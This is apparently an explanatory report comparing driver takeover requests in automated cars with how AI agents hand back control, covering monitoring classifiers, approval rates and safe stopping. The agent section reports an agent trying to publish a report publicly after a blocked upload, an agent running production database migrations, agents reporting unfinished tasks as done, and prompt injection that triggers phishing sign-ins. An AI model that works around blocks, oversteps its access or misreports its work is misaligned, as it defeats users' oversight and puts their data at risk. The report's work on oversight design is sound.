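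Official reporting in the United States does not track how customers respond to takeover requests. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration collects reports of certain crashes involving automated vehicles, which leaves out missed requests that end in a safe stop. California's disengagement reports, which supplied the takeover times of professional test drivers, apply to companies that are testing prototypes. Mercedes-Benz sold Drive Pilot in California under a deployment permit, which California DMV (2023) announced as the first for automated vehicles sold or leased to the public, so its customers' takeovers did not have to appear in those reports.

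For driverless taxis, the hardest part is deciding what to count. A taxi that waits at a junction with dark signals until a remote employee answers might not count as having performed a minimal risk maneuver under the ISO standard, even though it blocks the drivers behind it just the same. Waymo's account gives the number of dark signals its taxis crossed, but not how many taxis got stuck or for how long. A useful public record would list every unplanned stop in a traffic lane that exceeds a fixed duration, with its cause, its length and whether the car or a person ended it.

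## Models of the driver's response and of the choice between asking and stopping

When a car detects a limit, it can either ask the driver to take over or stop by itself. Which is safer depends on how the driver is likely to respond. Average takeover times are a poor guide to what one driver will do in one situation, so researchers have built models that predict when a driver will act and have used these predictions to set time budgets. The predictions can also be used to compare the risk of asking with the risk of stopping.

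### Acting once the evidence is strong enough

In an evidence-accumulation model, the driver collects signs of danger over time, such as brake lights or an obstacle that looms larger, and acts when their total reaches a threshold. If evidence builds up at a constant rate, the takeover time is

T = a / r + m

where a is the threshold, r the rate per second and m the time needed to move the hands or feet. Take a threshold of 1 and a movement time of 1 second. At a rate of 0.6 per second, the driver responds after about 2.7 seconds. Halving the rate to 0.3 moves the response to about 4.3 seconds.

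McDonald, Alambeigi and colleagues (2019), in *Toward Computational Simulations of Behavior During Automated Driving Takeovers*, describe an extended model that represents mental load as slower accumulation of evidence. They prefer accumulation models to simpler ones because, across experiments, takeover times vary more in conditions where the average is longer, and an accumulation model reproduces this pattern without further assumptions.

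The reason is that evidence also fluctuates at random. If σ measures the size of the fluctuations, a standard result gives the standard deviation of the time to reach the threshold as

σ × √a / r^1.5

With an invented σ of 0.3, halving the rate in the example adds 1.7 seconds to the average response time and increases the standard deviation from 0.6 to 1.8 seconds. The share of responses slower than 7 seconds rises from less than 1 in 10,000 to about 8%, so most of the harm from such a distraction can come from the slowest responses.

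### Why drivers with more time respond later

The rate is rarely constant, because an obstacle looks more threatening as it gets closer. Its image on the driver's retina grows, and the image's size divided by its growth rate equals the time to collision. The driver can therefore sense the urgency without knowing the speed or distance.

Suppose that evidence accumulates at a rate of k divided by the seconds left before a collision. If the car holds its speed, the takeover time is

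T = B × (1 − e^(−a/k)) + m

where B is the time budget. The decision time is then proportional to the budget, which would explain why drivers in many experiments use part of any extra time before they act.

The table compares this formula's results with averages from an experiment listed in the review by Liang and colleagues. The threshold and movement time are both 1, as before, and k is 3.2. In the last row, the takeover request adds evidence at a constant 0.2 per second. These values are invented to show the shape of the curves, not fitted to data.

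| Time budget | 3 s | 7 s | 11 s | 15 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured average takeover time | 2.1 s | 3.0 s | 3.5 s | 3.1 s |
| Looming obstacle only | 1.8 s | 2.9 s | 4.0 s | 5.0 s |
| Looming obstacle plus request | 1.7 s | 2.4 s | 2.9 s | 3.3 s |

A model that uses looming alone predicts times that keep growing, while the measured times level off. Adding the request makes the predicted times level off too, because a driver who hears an alarm need not wait for a distant obstacle to look dangerous. For this reason, McDonald and colleagues suggest treating warnings as an extra source of evidence. In a silent failure there is no warning, and a driver looking at a screen collects no visual evidence from the road either.

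### What happens when researchers fit these models to data

McDonald and colleagues reviewed takeover experiments and models of manual driving, but did not fit a model themselves. They concluded that drivers respond to an urgent takeover much as they do to an emergency in manual driving, but later. The successful fits they cite are for braking times in simulators. For real traffic, they cite evidence that the models reproduce several braking patterns qualitatively.

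McDonald and colleagues found no extensively validated model of a whole takeover. One model in their review, by Markkula, Romano and colleagues, covers most of a takeover. It links several decisions, including whether the car is catching up with the vehicle ahead, whether the braking so far is enough and whether the next lane is free. Where the driver looks determines for which of these decisions evidence can accumulate. The model qualitatively reproduced how Gold's drivers chose between braking and steering at different time budgets, but it left out the effects of handheld devices, warning type and practice. In November 2026, Wang and Zhou still cited McDonald and colleagues' judgment that evidence accumulation was the most promising approach.

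According to the project summary *Modeling Driver Behavior during Automated Vehicle Platooning Failure* (Safe-D National UTC, 2021), researchers fitted models using crashes and near-crashes from a large study of everyday driving and a simulator experiment on silent failures. Models based on looming matched drivers' responses better than models with a fixed distribution of reaction times. Drivers' decisions also depended critically on how far from the road they had last been looking.

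Dinparastdjadid (2020), in *Modeling Drivers' Takeover from Conditional Automation*, added time pressure. She modeled simulator takeovers with time budgets of 3, 6 and 9 seconds, using a threshold that falls over time, so drivers need less evidence the longer they wait. If the threshold starts at 1 and falls by 0.1 per second, the slower driver in the first example responds after 3.5 seconds instead of 4.3. Her model predicts when the driver responds and whether the driver brakes or steers. She also found that the experimental conditions affected fast and slow responses differently, which an analysis of averages would miss.

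These models can fit the data well even when their parameter estimates are wrong. In the first formula, takeover time depends only on the ratio of threshold to rate, so a cautious driver who collects evidence quickly can have the same takeover time as a hasty one who collects it slowly. Dinparastdjadid gives an example in which different parameter values produce similar takeover times and choices. *Human-Machine Interaction in Automated Vehicles* (2024) fitted an accumulation model to simulator drivers who took over without being asked, and estimated higher thresholds where it also estimated faster accumulation. Drivers could really differ in this way, or the pattern could arise because the two changes have nearly opposite effects on takeover time.

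The ambiguity may not matter for predicting takeover times, but it matters to a designer who wants to know whether a louder alarm or a simpler display would help, because that depends on the cause of the delay. Applications outside takeovers give the approach some further support. *Knowing When to Move* (2026), for example, cites models of this type for pedestrians deciding whether to cross a road.

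### Predicting trouble after the driver takes over

A bounded-rationality model assumes that drivers pursue sensible goals but see imperfectly, react late and have limited time to think. *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used such a model to predict crashes in the seconds after a takeover.

A simulated driver first learned by trial and error, with rewards for making progress and penalties for crashing or leaving the road. It was then given three limitations. It misjudges distances, usually by more when other vehicles are farther away. It reacts strongly to objects that loom toward it. Its steering and pedal inputs take effect after a delay of up to 2 seconds.

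The size of each limitation can change from moment to moment. While a real person drives, the system runs 20 versions of the simulated driver and checks which ones best match the person's last half second of driving. It uses those versions to simulate the next 3 seconds and issues a warning if the simulation ends in a collision.

The data came from 41 people aged 20 to 35, who each took over 32 times in a simulator. Their car approached roadworks in its lane at 100 km/h, and they had 4 to 10 seconds' notice. Before taking over, they had been watching a video, playing a phone game, reading a book or watching the road. Sun and colleagues tested the model on 200 takeovers that ended in a collision. The table gives the share of these collisions that each method predicted early enough.

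| Warning before the collision | Adaptive model | Simulated driver without limitations | Assuming constant speed and direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 0.5 s | 89.5% | 41.5% | 22.0% |
| At least 1 s | 80.5% | 12.0% | 19.5% |
| At least 2 s | 58.5% | 0% | 15.0% |

In one of these cases, the driver braked about a second after the request, then changed lanes and collided with a car approaching from behind. The model predicted the collision 2.6 seconds in advance, which could be enough time for the car to resist the lane change.

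The test included only takeovers that ended in collisions, so it gives no false-alarm rate. A system that always warned would have scored 100%. Suppose 1 in 10,000 real takeovers ends in a crash, and the model catches 90% of the crashes but also warns in 1% of safe takeovers. In a million takeovers, it would issue 90 correct warnings and about 10,000 false ones. Unnecessary beeps might be tolerable at that rate, but unnecessary steering interventions could themselves cause crashes.

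Sun and colleagues also checked whether the estimated limitations matched drivers' eye movements. When the model estimated unusually poor distance perception, unusual eye movements occurred at the same time in more than three quarters of cases on average. This is limited support because the criteria for unusual eye movements were broad and any overlap in time counted as a match, so many matches could have occurred by chance. About half of the periods with unusual eye movements had no counterpart in the model's estimates.

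The model starts only when the driver has taken over. It could help a car decide how much assistance to keep active after a handover, but it does not predict whether the driver will respond to a request.

### Fitting the time budget to the driver

An adaptive system sets the time budget for each takeover as

time budget = predicted takeover time + buffer

where the buffer is the time left for the maneuver after the driver's first input. A driver who is reading a book would get an earlier request than one who is looking at the road.

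Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition*, tried to find the right buffer in a simulator at Delft University of Technology. The setup matches that of the experiment on perceived and measured takeover quality by Liang, Kästle and colleagues. The 57 drivers each took over nine times, with a fixed time budget of 7 seconds. The car drove at 100 km/h, and drivers had to change lanes to get past a crash site. After each takeover, they used a slider to show how much more or less time they would have liked, up to 10 seconds either way.

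No driver crashed. Heavier traffic worsened all six measures of the takeover, including braking, steering and the driver's own ratings. A harder memory task reduced the minimum time to collision and made drivers feel less safe, but did not significantly affect how hard they braked or steered. Takeovers with a buffer of 5 to 6 seconds had the best results on nearly every measure.

Drivers generally wanted a time budget of more than 7 seconds. Those who took over within 3 seconds preferred a buffer of about 6.35 seconds, and slower drivers preferred about 5.30. Liang and colleagues proposed setting the budget by adding the preferred buffer to the driver's predicted takeover time. Oddly, this rule reduces the budget from 9.35 to 8.4 seconds when the predicted time rises from 3.0 to 3.1 seconds. A line that they fitted to the same preferences, 6.14 seconds plus 0.86 times the takeover time, avoids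 this drop.

The experiment cannot show that a longer buffer makes a takeover safer. Every driver had 7 seconds, so the buffer was 7 seconds minus the takeover time, and the drivers with long buffers were those who had responded quickly. They may have done better because they were more skilled or faced an easier situation. The buffer also could not exceed 7 seconds, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether the benefit levels off after 5 or 6. In earlier work by Li and colleagues, which the paper cites, drivers who could choose between 3, 4, 5 and 6 seconds preferred 4.

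The adaptive rule predicted drivers' preferred time budgets with an average error 13% smaller than that of a fixed 7-second budget. But the researchers had derived the rule from the same drivers' preferences, and most of them had wanted more than 7 seconds. A fixed budget of 8 or 9 seconds would have been a fairer comparison. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that no participant experienced an adaptive budget.

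### When the car sees the limit too late

A more basic objection is that the car often cannot choose when to ask. If a truck loses its load 80 meters ahead, the car cannot gain time by making predictions about the driver. Liang and colleagues accept this and intend their rule mainly for situations that are not time-critical. They say that in a sudden cut-in, the car should issue the request or take evasive action immediately.

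Even so, the car can extend the time budget somewhat by slowing down. In the earlier example, the car is traveling at 30 m/s when it detects a blocked lane 240 meters ahead, which leaves 8 seconds. Under the Delft rule, a driver with a predicted takeover time of 3 seconds should get 9.35 seconds. If the car starts braking gently at 1 m/s² when it issues the request, it takes 9.5 seconds to reach the blockage.

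It could also slow down before any problem appears. If the sensors can detect a blocked lane at a distance R, the highest speed that leaves enough time is

v = R / (predicted takeover time + buffer)

For a range of 240 meters, this speed is 103 km/h if the driver's predicted takeover time is 2 seconds and 84 km/h if it is 5 seconds. With a fixed sensor range, an adaptive time budget therefore requires the car to drive more slowly when the driver is expected to take longer to respond. Slowing down whenever the driver picks up a book would annoy some people, and driving at 84 km/h among faster traffic carries its own risk. If the driver needs more time than the car can provide, the remaining option is to stop without relying on the driver.

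### Comparing the risk of asking with the risk of stopping

The following model is a simple illustration of that choice, and all its risk figures are invented. It uses four quantities:

- p, the chance that the driver responds in time
- q, the risk of a crash if the driver takes over in time
- s, the risk of a crash if the car stops now
- s′, the risk of a crash if the car first asks, gets no response and then stops

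Simulator studies of takeover times bear on p, studies of takeover quality on q, and studies of the automatic stop on s. Asking first is safer when

pq + (1 − p)s′ < s

The left side combines the two things that can happen after a request. If a timely takeover is safer than stopping now, and stopping now is safer than stopping later, the condition becomes

p > (s′ − s) / (s′ − q)

Suppose q, s and s′ are 1, 5 and 20 in 10,000. Asking is then safer than stopping now if p exceeds 15/19, or about 0.79. If p is 0.9, asking carries a risk of 2.9 in 10,000, compared with 5 in 10,000 for stopping now. If p is 0.7, the risk of asking rises to 6.7 in 10,000.

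If waiting adds no risk, s′ equals s, and the choice depends only on how q compares with s. Asking then adds no risk even if the driver will probably not respond, provided that a takeover would be safer than a stop. As waiting gets more dangerous, the driver must be more likely to respond for asking to be the safer choice. With q and s unchanged, p must exceed 0.56 if s′ is 10 in 10,000, and 0.98 if s′ is 200 in 10,000.

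The quality of the takeover matters too. If q rises from 1 to 4 in 10,000, the required p rises from 0.79 to 0.94. At 5 in 10,000, q equals the risk of stopping now, so asking can't be safer, however quickly the driver responds. A driver who grabs the wheel at once but does not know what is in the next lane would raise both p and q.

### How long to wait for an answer

A longer wait lowers p, because more drivers have time to respond, but it raises s′, because the car has less room to stop if the driver doesn't respond. The next table uses the illustrative distribution of takeover times from the simulator section, with a mean of 2.7 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.5 seconds. It keeps q at 1 in 10,000 and assumes that s′ rises steeply as the car nears the hazard. All risks are per 10,000.

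| Wait | Drivers who respond in time | s′ | Risk of asking | Risk if 5% of drivers are asleep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 s | 92.6% | 10 | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| 7 s | 98.2% | 20 | 1.3 | 2.3 |
| 10 s | 99.7% | 200 | 1.6 | 11.5 |

If all drivers are awake, a wait of 7 seconds is best. If 5% are asleep and will not respond, 5 seconds is better, and waiting 10 seconds is more dangerous than stopping immediately, which has a risk of 5. A longer wait doesn't help sleeping drivers, and it brings their cars closer to the hazard.

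Driver monitoring is therefore useful if it can separate these groups, because a car that detects closed eyes could stop early without shortening the wait for other drivers. Regulation 157 requires a car that is waiting for the driver to respond to still brake for a blocked lane, so s′ should stay well below the 200 in the last row as long as the sensors and brakes work.

### A planned exit, sudden roadworks and a sensor fault

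The same comparison gives different results in three situations. The risks are again invented and are given per 10,000. The values of p for the roadworks and the fault come from the distribution above, with 5 seconds available at the roadworks and 3 seconds after the fault.

| Situation | q | s | s′ | p must exceed | Assumed p | Risk of asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planned exit | 1 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0.99 | 1.0 |
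| Sudden roadworks | 3 | 5 | 20 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 4.2 |
| Severe sensor fault | 2 | 10 | 100 | 0.92 | 0.68 | 33.4 |

The car should ask the driver to take over before a planned exit, because it can ask early enough to repeat the request and still stop just as safely if nobody answers. Even the slowest driver in Eriksson and Stanton's simulator, who needed almost 26 seconds to take over, would be in time if the car asked a minute before the exit.

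At sudden roadworks, asking is only slightly safer than stopping, and what the driver is doing can reverse the result. The meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues suggests that holding a device increases takeover time by about 26%. This would reduce the share of drivers who respond within 5 seconds to 84% and raise the risk of asking to 5.7, above the 5 for stopping. The car should ask and slow down at the same time. Slowing down gives the driver longer to respond and lowers s′, because less braking remains if the driver does not answer, but the drivers behind have to react to it.

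After a severe sensor fault, the car may be unable to follow its lane for more than a few seconds. Stopping immediately is risky, but waiting for the driver is worse, because a third of drivers would not respond in time and the car would meanwhile be driving with almost no view of the road. Regulation 157 allows an immediate stop in such cases. The car can still sound the alarm as it brakes, so that a driver who is ready can take over. In a silent failure, the car does not detect the fault, so it cannot choose between asking the driver to take over and stopping.

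### Which of these quantities researchers have measured

p is the best known of the four quantities, but mostly for simulator participants who are awake and expect a request. It could be lower for owners on an ordinary trip.

Experiments can compare q between conditions but have not established its size. In the Delft simulator, none of 513 takeovers ended in a crash. In the experiment by Sun and colleagues, the 200 collisions were 57.3% of the total. This implies about 350 collisions in 1,312 takeovers, or 27%. The two groups faced different traffic and had different amounts of time, so the gap mainly reflects how much q depends on the scenario. Even the Delft result is compatible with a crash risk of up to about 0.6%, if the takeovers are independent. Showing that the risk is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 takeovers without a crash.

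The evidence on s comes from simulated rear-end collisions and expert rankings of stopping places, but there is no crash rate per automatic stop. The takeover experiments and stopping studies described so far do not measure s′. An experiment could measure it by comparing immediate stops with stops after an unanswered request in otherwise identical traffic.

The comparison depends only on the relative sizes of q, s and s′, not on exact crash rates. If all three were ten times as high, p would still have to exceed 0.79. A designer could therefore use a simulator to find out whether a late stop is twice or twenty times as dangerous as an early one. The estimates would have to cover the whole event, including the time the car stands on the road and when somebody drives it away. They should also weight crashes by severity, since a scrape beside roadworks is less serious than a truck hitting a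 stationary car.

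## Handing back or stopping when an AI agent falters

An AI agent is a software system, usually built on a language model, that uses tools to carry out multi-step tasks, for example by running commands or clicking through websites. When it cannot or should not continue alone, it can ask a person for approval, return control, pause, undo its work or end the task. A conditionally automated car faces a similar choice, but the person using an agent usually has far longer than 10 seconds to respond, and the agent often has no obvious equivalent of the hard shoulder as a safe place to stop.

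### What triggers a request or a stop

Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are coding agents, which edit files and run commands for programmers. In Claude Code's manual mode, a person approves most actions that change files, run commands or reach the network. In auto mode, a second language model, called the classifier, reviews the riskier actions instead. Codex has a similar feature, Auto-review, in which a separate agent reviews actions that would leave the sandbox, a restricted area where Codex may work freely.

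Anthropic began making auto mode the default for individual and team subscribers on 14 August 2026 (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). According to Anthropic's current documentation, *Permission modes*, auto mode is the default on every plan, but only for sessions that a person starts in a terminal or the VS Code editor. Automated runs start in manual mode, where an action that needs approval runs only if the user has arranged approval in advance.

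| Product | Trigger | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, auto mode | 3 blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session | Auto mode pauses and a person decides on the next action |
| Claude Code, auto mode with nobody to ask | The same | The action does not run, but the agent keeps working |
| Codex, Auto-review | 3 denials in a row, or 10 in the last 50 reviews | The agent's current turn ends |
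| ChatGPT cloud browser | A sign-in page | The agent pauses until the user signs in |
| ChatGPT cloud browser | A payment, a booking or another action that is hard to reverse | The agent asks for confirmation |
| ChatGPT cloud browser | The agent is stuck | The agent asks the user to take over the browser |
| Gemini in Chrome | A final payment, terms of service or a new account | The agent may ask the user to take over |
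| Gemini in Chrome | Sending a message, submitting a form or scheduling an event, among others | The agent aims to ask for confirmation |

The limits for coding agents apply to repeated blocks. After a single block, Claude Code usually looks for a safer route or asks the user. OpenAI's *Auto-review* sets a stricter rule for Codex, which must not pursue the same outcome through a workaround and must either find a materially safer alternative or stop and ask.

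Claude Code keeps a running total of blocked actions, while Codex counts denials within 50 reviews. If one in six reviewed actions fails the review, evenly spaced, Claude Code reaches its limit of 20 after about 120 reviews, and the person has to step in. Codex never reaches its limit of 10 denials in 50 reviews, so it can continue indefinitely. Codex's limit therefore catches an agent that is failing now, while Claude Code's also catches one that fails occasionally over a long session.

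A limit matters because a persistent agent has more chances to get a dangerous action past an imperfect check. If a check has an 89% chance of catching each dangerous attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 30% for three attempts and 90% for 20. Real attempts are not independent, since a classifier will probably block the same command each time, but they become closer to independent when the agent rewords its command.

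None of these triggers reverses what the agent has already done. Claude Code's limit only hands a decision to the person, and Codex's only ends the turn.

### Browser agents that hand over the controls

Browser agents have a clearer counterpart to the takeover request. ChatGPT's cloud browser runs on a remote computer, so a task can continue after the user closes their laptop. According to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, the agent pauses when it needs information, a sign-in or a confirmation. In July 2026, OpenAI warned that a task would end if a website required a sign-in or a payment. OpenAI has since added a handover, which lets the agent continue with tasks it previously had to abandon.

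Google expects more supervision. In *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*, Google calls monitoring the most important protection and holds the user responsible for the agent's mistakes, including unexpected purchases. This resembles Level 2 driving, whereas OpenAI's invitation to leave the conversation is closer to Level 3. Google also acknowledges that Gemini may request a takeover for a step it could normally do itself. Each such request takes little effort to answer, but repeated requests could lead people to respond without much thought.

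When Gemini Spark, Google's more general agent, is using the browser, the Stop button in the browser's side panel ends the browsing, but the agent may continue the task in a remote browser or with another tool. To cancel the task completely, the user has to press a different Stop button.

Returning control to the agent can also fail. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* describes a product, since withdrawn, that protected passwords by taking no screenshots while the user was in control. When the agent resumed, it had missed what happened in the meantime, like a driver who has been reading. It tried to continue from its earlier state, but sometimes had to set up the run again or ask for another takeover.

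### How often agents ask and people interrupt

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) has the largest set of measurements. It covers Claude Code in late 2025 and early 2026, before auto mode became the default. New users interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, and experienced users in about 9%. A turn runs from the user's message until the agent stops working. Experienced users also approved everything automatically in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for new users.

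Anthropic interprets this as a shift in supervision from approving each action to stepping in when something goes wrong. The interruption rate alone does not show that people were catching errors. They interrupted to provide missing context or corrections in 32% of cases, because the agent was slow or doing too much in 17%, and because they already had enough help in 7%. Experienced users may also have given the agent harder tasks, which offer more reasons to interrupt.

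On complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and more than twice as often as on the simplest tasks. Its most common reason for stopping was to offer a choice between approaches (35%), and only 11% of stops were requests for approval. Most of the stops that Anthropic lists were therefore requests for facts, access or preferences that the person was well placed to supply. A takeover request in a car is harder to meet because the driver must resume the whole task. Claude, the model under study, sorted the reasons into categories itself, so the percentages depend on its judgment.

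In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) recorded 20 people doing 400 web tasks with an agent. On standard tasks, the person carried out 1.6 of 8.7 steps on average and worked for 24 of 117 seconds. On tasks participants chose themselves, the figures were 0.9 of 7 steps and 14 of 86 seconds. Some people rarely intervened, others stepped in late and finished the task themselves, and a more collaborative group made short corrections and gave control back. Participants intervened to correct errors, to add preferences they had not mentioned, and sometimes to prevent a mistake they could not have undone.

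Those times measure how long people worked, not how long the agent waited for them. No one appears to have published measurements of how long people take to respond to an agent's request. Such a study would have to separate people watching the screen, who may answer in seconds, from people who have gone home and may not answer until the next morning.

Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, report that Codex stops for human approval about 200 times less often with automated review than without it. In their illustrative example from use within OpenAI, an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 720 need review. The reviewer denies 7, and the agent then finds a safer route in 4 of these cases and asks the user in 3.

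### Whether people catch errors

People approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Anthropic. That figure is hard to interpret by itself, because most of the requests are probably harmless. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation but not what it measured.

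Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected the dangerous command. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The results also suggest that a person would add little to the classifier. Auto mode missed 116 commands, and the testers caught 6 of those, or 5%. If people and the classifier made unrelated mistakes, the testers should have caught about 16. The commands that got past the classifier therefore seem to have been hard for people to spot too. A person who saw only a few requests a day might read them more carefully, but even early in a session the testers missed most of the dangerous commands.

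Anthropic sells the product and designed the test, and the testers may have been less careful than real users because they were not protecting their own work. The gap is still large. Separately, Anthropic compared sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker because users chose their own mode and a model graded the harm.

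Claude Code's handback after repeated blocks is therefore a strange safeguard, since it moves the decision from the classifier to the user, who is worse at detecting dangerous commands. It makes more sense if the classifier lacks context about the user's systems that the user may have, which Anthropic says is usually the reason for repeated blocks. Claude Code should then ask for that context, such as whether a server is a test machine, instead of just asking for a yes or no. The programmer Simon Willison accepts that constant confirmation does not produce safe behavior, but points out that auto mode still let 11% of the dangerous commands through.

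Claude Code users approve plans less readily, rejecting 39% of those the agent presents before it starts. They may be objecting to its approach rather than catching errors, but people seem to engage more with a decision that shapes the whole task than with one more command in a long series.

### Reconstructing what the agent did

A person who returns to an agent has to work out what it has done. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) had eight people use three existing agents for tasks such as booking travel and processing invoices. When the result was wrong, participants usually read the agent's history from the beginning to find the error. Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end. Requests to confirm intermediate work were very rare in nine agent systems the researchers tried. Some systems could pause, but only when they lacked something such as login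 details.

The researchers then built a model that determines when the agent should request a check, and tested it with 48 people. Checks along the way reduced task completion time by 13.5% compared with one check at the end, and 81% of participants preferred them.

A simpler model shows the trade-off. Suppose that the agent makes an error with probability p at each step, a check takes c seconds, and rereading and redoing a step takes s seconds. With a check every n steps, an error goes unnoticed for about half the interval, so the cost per step is roughly

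c/n + p × s × n/2

The cost is lowest when

n = √(2c / (p × s))

Zhou and colleagues cite a success rate of 30% on ten-step tasks, or an error rate of about 11% per step. If a check takes as long as redoing one step, the best interval between checks is about 4 steps. Newer agents make fewer errors, and at 1% per step the interval grows to 14 steps. The formula assumes that the person spots the error at the check, but the experiment with dangerous commands gives reason to doubt this.

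A person who runs several agents has more requests to answer. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* quotes an engineer at Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company, who usually has three or four sessions open and checks in when he needs to. Suppose four agents each take an action every 10 seconds. At the rates in OpenAI's example, the person would get 1.7 requests a minute if they approved everything manually, and about one every 2.3 hours with automated review. The lower rate would avoid the kind of overload that stranded some of Waymo's taxis during a power cut, but each request would come after about 3,300 actions that the person had not been asked about.

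### Drivers and agents compared

The table separates what researchers or developers have reported about agents from what is only an inference from driving.

| | Driver | Person behind an agent | Basis for the claim about agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to respond | Seconds | Often minutes or hours | Product documentation; no measured response times |
| What the person has missed | The current traffic | The history of the task | A study of eight users |
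| A quick response without understanding | Grabs the wheel, then steers badly | Approves a dangerous command | An experiment with 1,053 testers |
| Effect of many requests | Faster responses in simulators | Fewer caught errors | The same experiment |
| Effect of very rare requests | Possibly slower responses | Possibly less knowledge of the task | Inference from driving |
| Several machines failing at once | Does not arise for a driver in the car | Requests queue up | Inference from driverless taxis |
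| Failure without a request | The car drifts out of its lane | The agent reports an unfinished task as done | Google lists it as a possible mistake; frequency unknown |
| Nobody responds | The car stops itself | The agent waits, continues or ends its turn | Product documentation |

Drivers in simulators responded faster with each takeover, partly because they learned which movements to make. But approving an AI agent's command takes one click, so there is little skill to gain, and repetition seems mainly to make people less attentive.

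Silent failures are as hard to handle for agents as for cars. OpenAI acknowledges that Auto-review evaluates an action only when the agent asks to cross a boundary. If an agent misreads an invoice and enters the wrong amount in a file it is allowed to edit, it does not trigger a review. Limits on repeated blocks do not help either, because no action has been blocked.

### A safe stop for an agent

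A useful definition of a safe stop for an agent is a state that does not get worse if left alone. This definition adapts the minimal risk condition from driving and does not come from a study of agents. It requires more than inactivity. Just as a stopped car can still be in danger, a stopped agent may have left a program running, or other people may be using data that it has only half changed.

A database migration, which moves stored data into a new structure, shows the difference. Anthropic's internal log of incidents in which agents overstepped includes one where an agent attempted migrations against a production database, the live one that a business depends on. Claude Code's auto mode now blocks production migrations by default, so in this example the user has explicitly approved the migration.

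The agent is moving the addresses of a million customers into a new table, in ten groups of 100,000. For each group it copies the addresses, checks the copies and then switches the company's website to the new table. It has finished four groups and copied 60,000 addresses from the fifth when its commands start to fail.

If the agent stops immediately, those 60,000 customers have an address in both tables. The website still uses the old table for them, so any change of address reaches only the old copy. If one customer in a thousand moves each day, 60 of the new copies go out of date daily. Nothing looks broken, but somebody who later resumes with the next customer on the list could switch the website to those outdated addresses.

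If the agent hands the task back in this state, the person has time but doesn't understand what the agent has done. Suppose the log contains 400 commands and each takes 10 seconds to read. Reading it all would take more than an hour, and only two or three addresses would go out of date in that time. The main danger is that the person will skip the log and tell the agent to continue.

The agent can instead finish or reverse the current group before it asks for help. If it deletes the 60,000 copies, the website uses the new table for four groups and the old table for six, and every customer has one current address. This arrangement is untidy, but it can wait until Monday. The agent can also describe it in a sentence, so the person no longer has to work out how far an unfinished step got.

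Whether the agent should finish the current group or reverse it depends on the cause. Finishing is reasonable if the agent has only lost permission to start the next group, but it would spread the damage if the copying itself is faulty. Neither option is enough if the agent has been garbling addresses since the first group without detecting it. The state would appear stable to the agent, but the website is already using those addresses, so parcels will keep going astray.

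A permission system can itself cause an unsafe stop if it allows the copying but blocks the deletion needed to reverse it, which leaves the agent stuck in the middle of a step. The user or the classifier should therefore review the whole step, including how to undo it, before the agent begins. The motion planner for city streets described earlier applies the same rule. It commits to a stretch of road only if the car could stop after it. Applying that rule to agents is an inference from driving, and nobody appears to have tested whether it reduces harm.

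Drafting a document needs none of this, because the agent can pause mid-sentence without causing harm. The incomplete draft will be no worse the next day, and the user can read it in a few minutes and delete whatever is wrong. Finishing the current section first would waste time if the agent has misunderstood the assignment. The exception is a document that other people are already using or that another program will send automatically.

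In some software tasks, even a few seconds' delay is too long. *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (2026) describes NightWatch, which monitors the screen while an agent decides what to do. In one task, another server raised an alarm about one second after the agent began to think about the first. In another task, colored squares changed places during the 5.8 seconds the agent took to produce a click. NightWatch discarded the click, which would have hit the wrong square. A person's approval could become outdated in the same way, so an agent working on a changing screen should check the screen again after it receives an answer.

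### Where the comparison with driving misleads

Time pressure shapes nearly every part of the handover in driving. In most software tasks, slow responses are not the main problem, and using louder alerts or bigger buttons to make people respond faster could encourage them to approve an agent's requests without reading them.

Unlike a car coming to a stop, a blocked agent can also look for another way to complete its task. In one case Anthropic describes, an upload to an internal drive failed, and the agent tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. The classifier blocked this and prompted the user for a decision. The upload failure was harmless, but the agent's response could have leaked the report. Research on takeovers offers no guidance on limiting such workarounds.

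Driving studies treat a takeover request as a genuine signal from the car, but an AI agent's request may be part of an attack. Hidden instructions on a web page can lead the agent to ask for something harmful, such as having the user sign in on a fake page. For this reason, OpenAI has a separate model check sign-in requests for signs of phishing before the user sees them.

People can also undo much of what an agent does, which gives agents an advantage over cars. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its programming interface appeared irreversible. For the rest, letting the agent continue and correcting mistakes afterwards may be safer than interrupting somebody who will approve without reading. But the risk of an irreversible action grows with the length of the task. Zhou and colleagues describe tasks of about 30 steps, and if each step had an independent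 0.8% chance of being irreversible, 21% of such tasks would contain at least one irreversible step. Irreversible actions probably cluster in certain kinds of work, such as sending emails to customers, so a designer could reserve requests for those actions and make each request specific enough to be worth reading.
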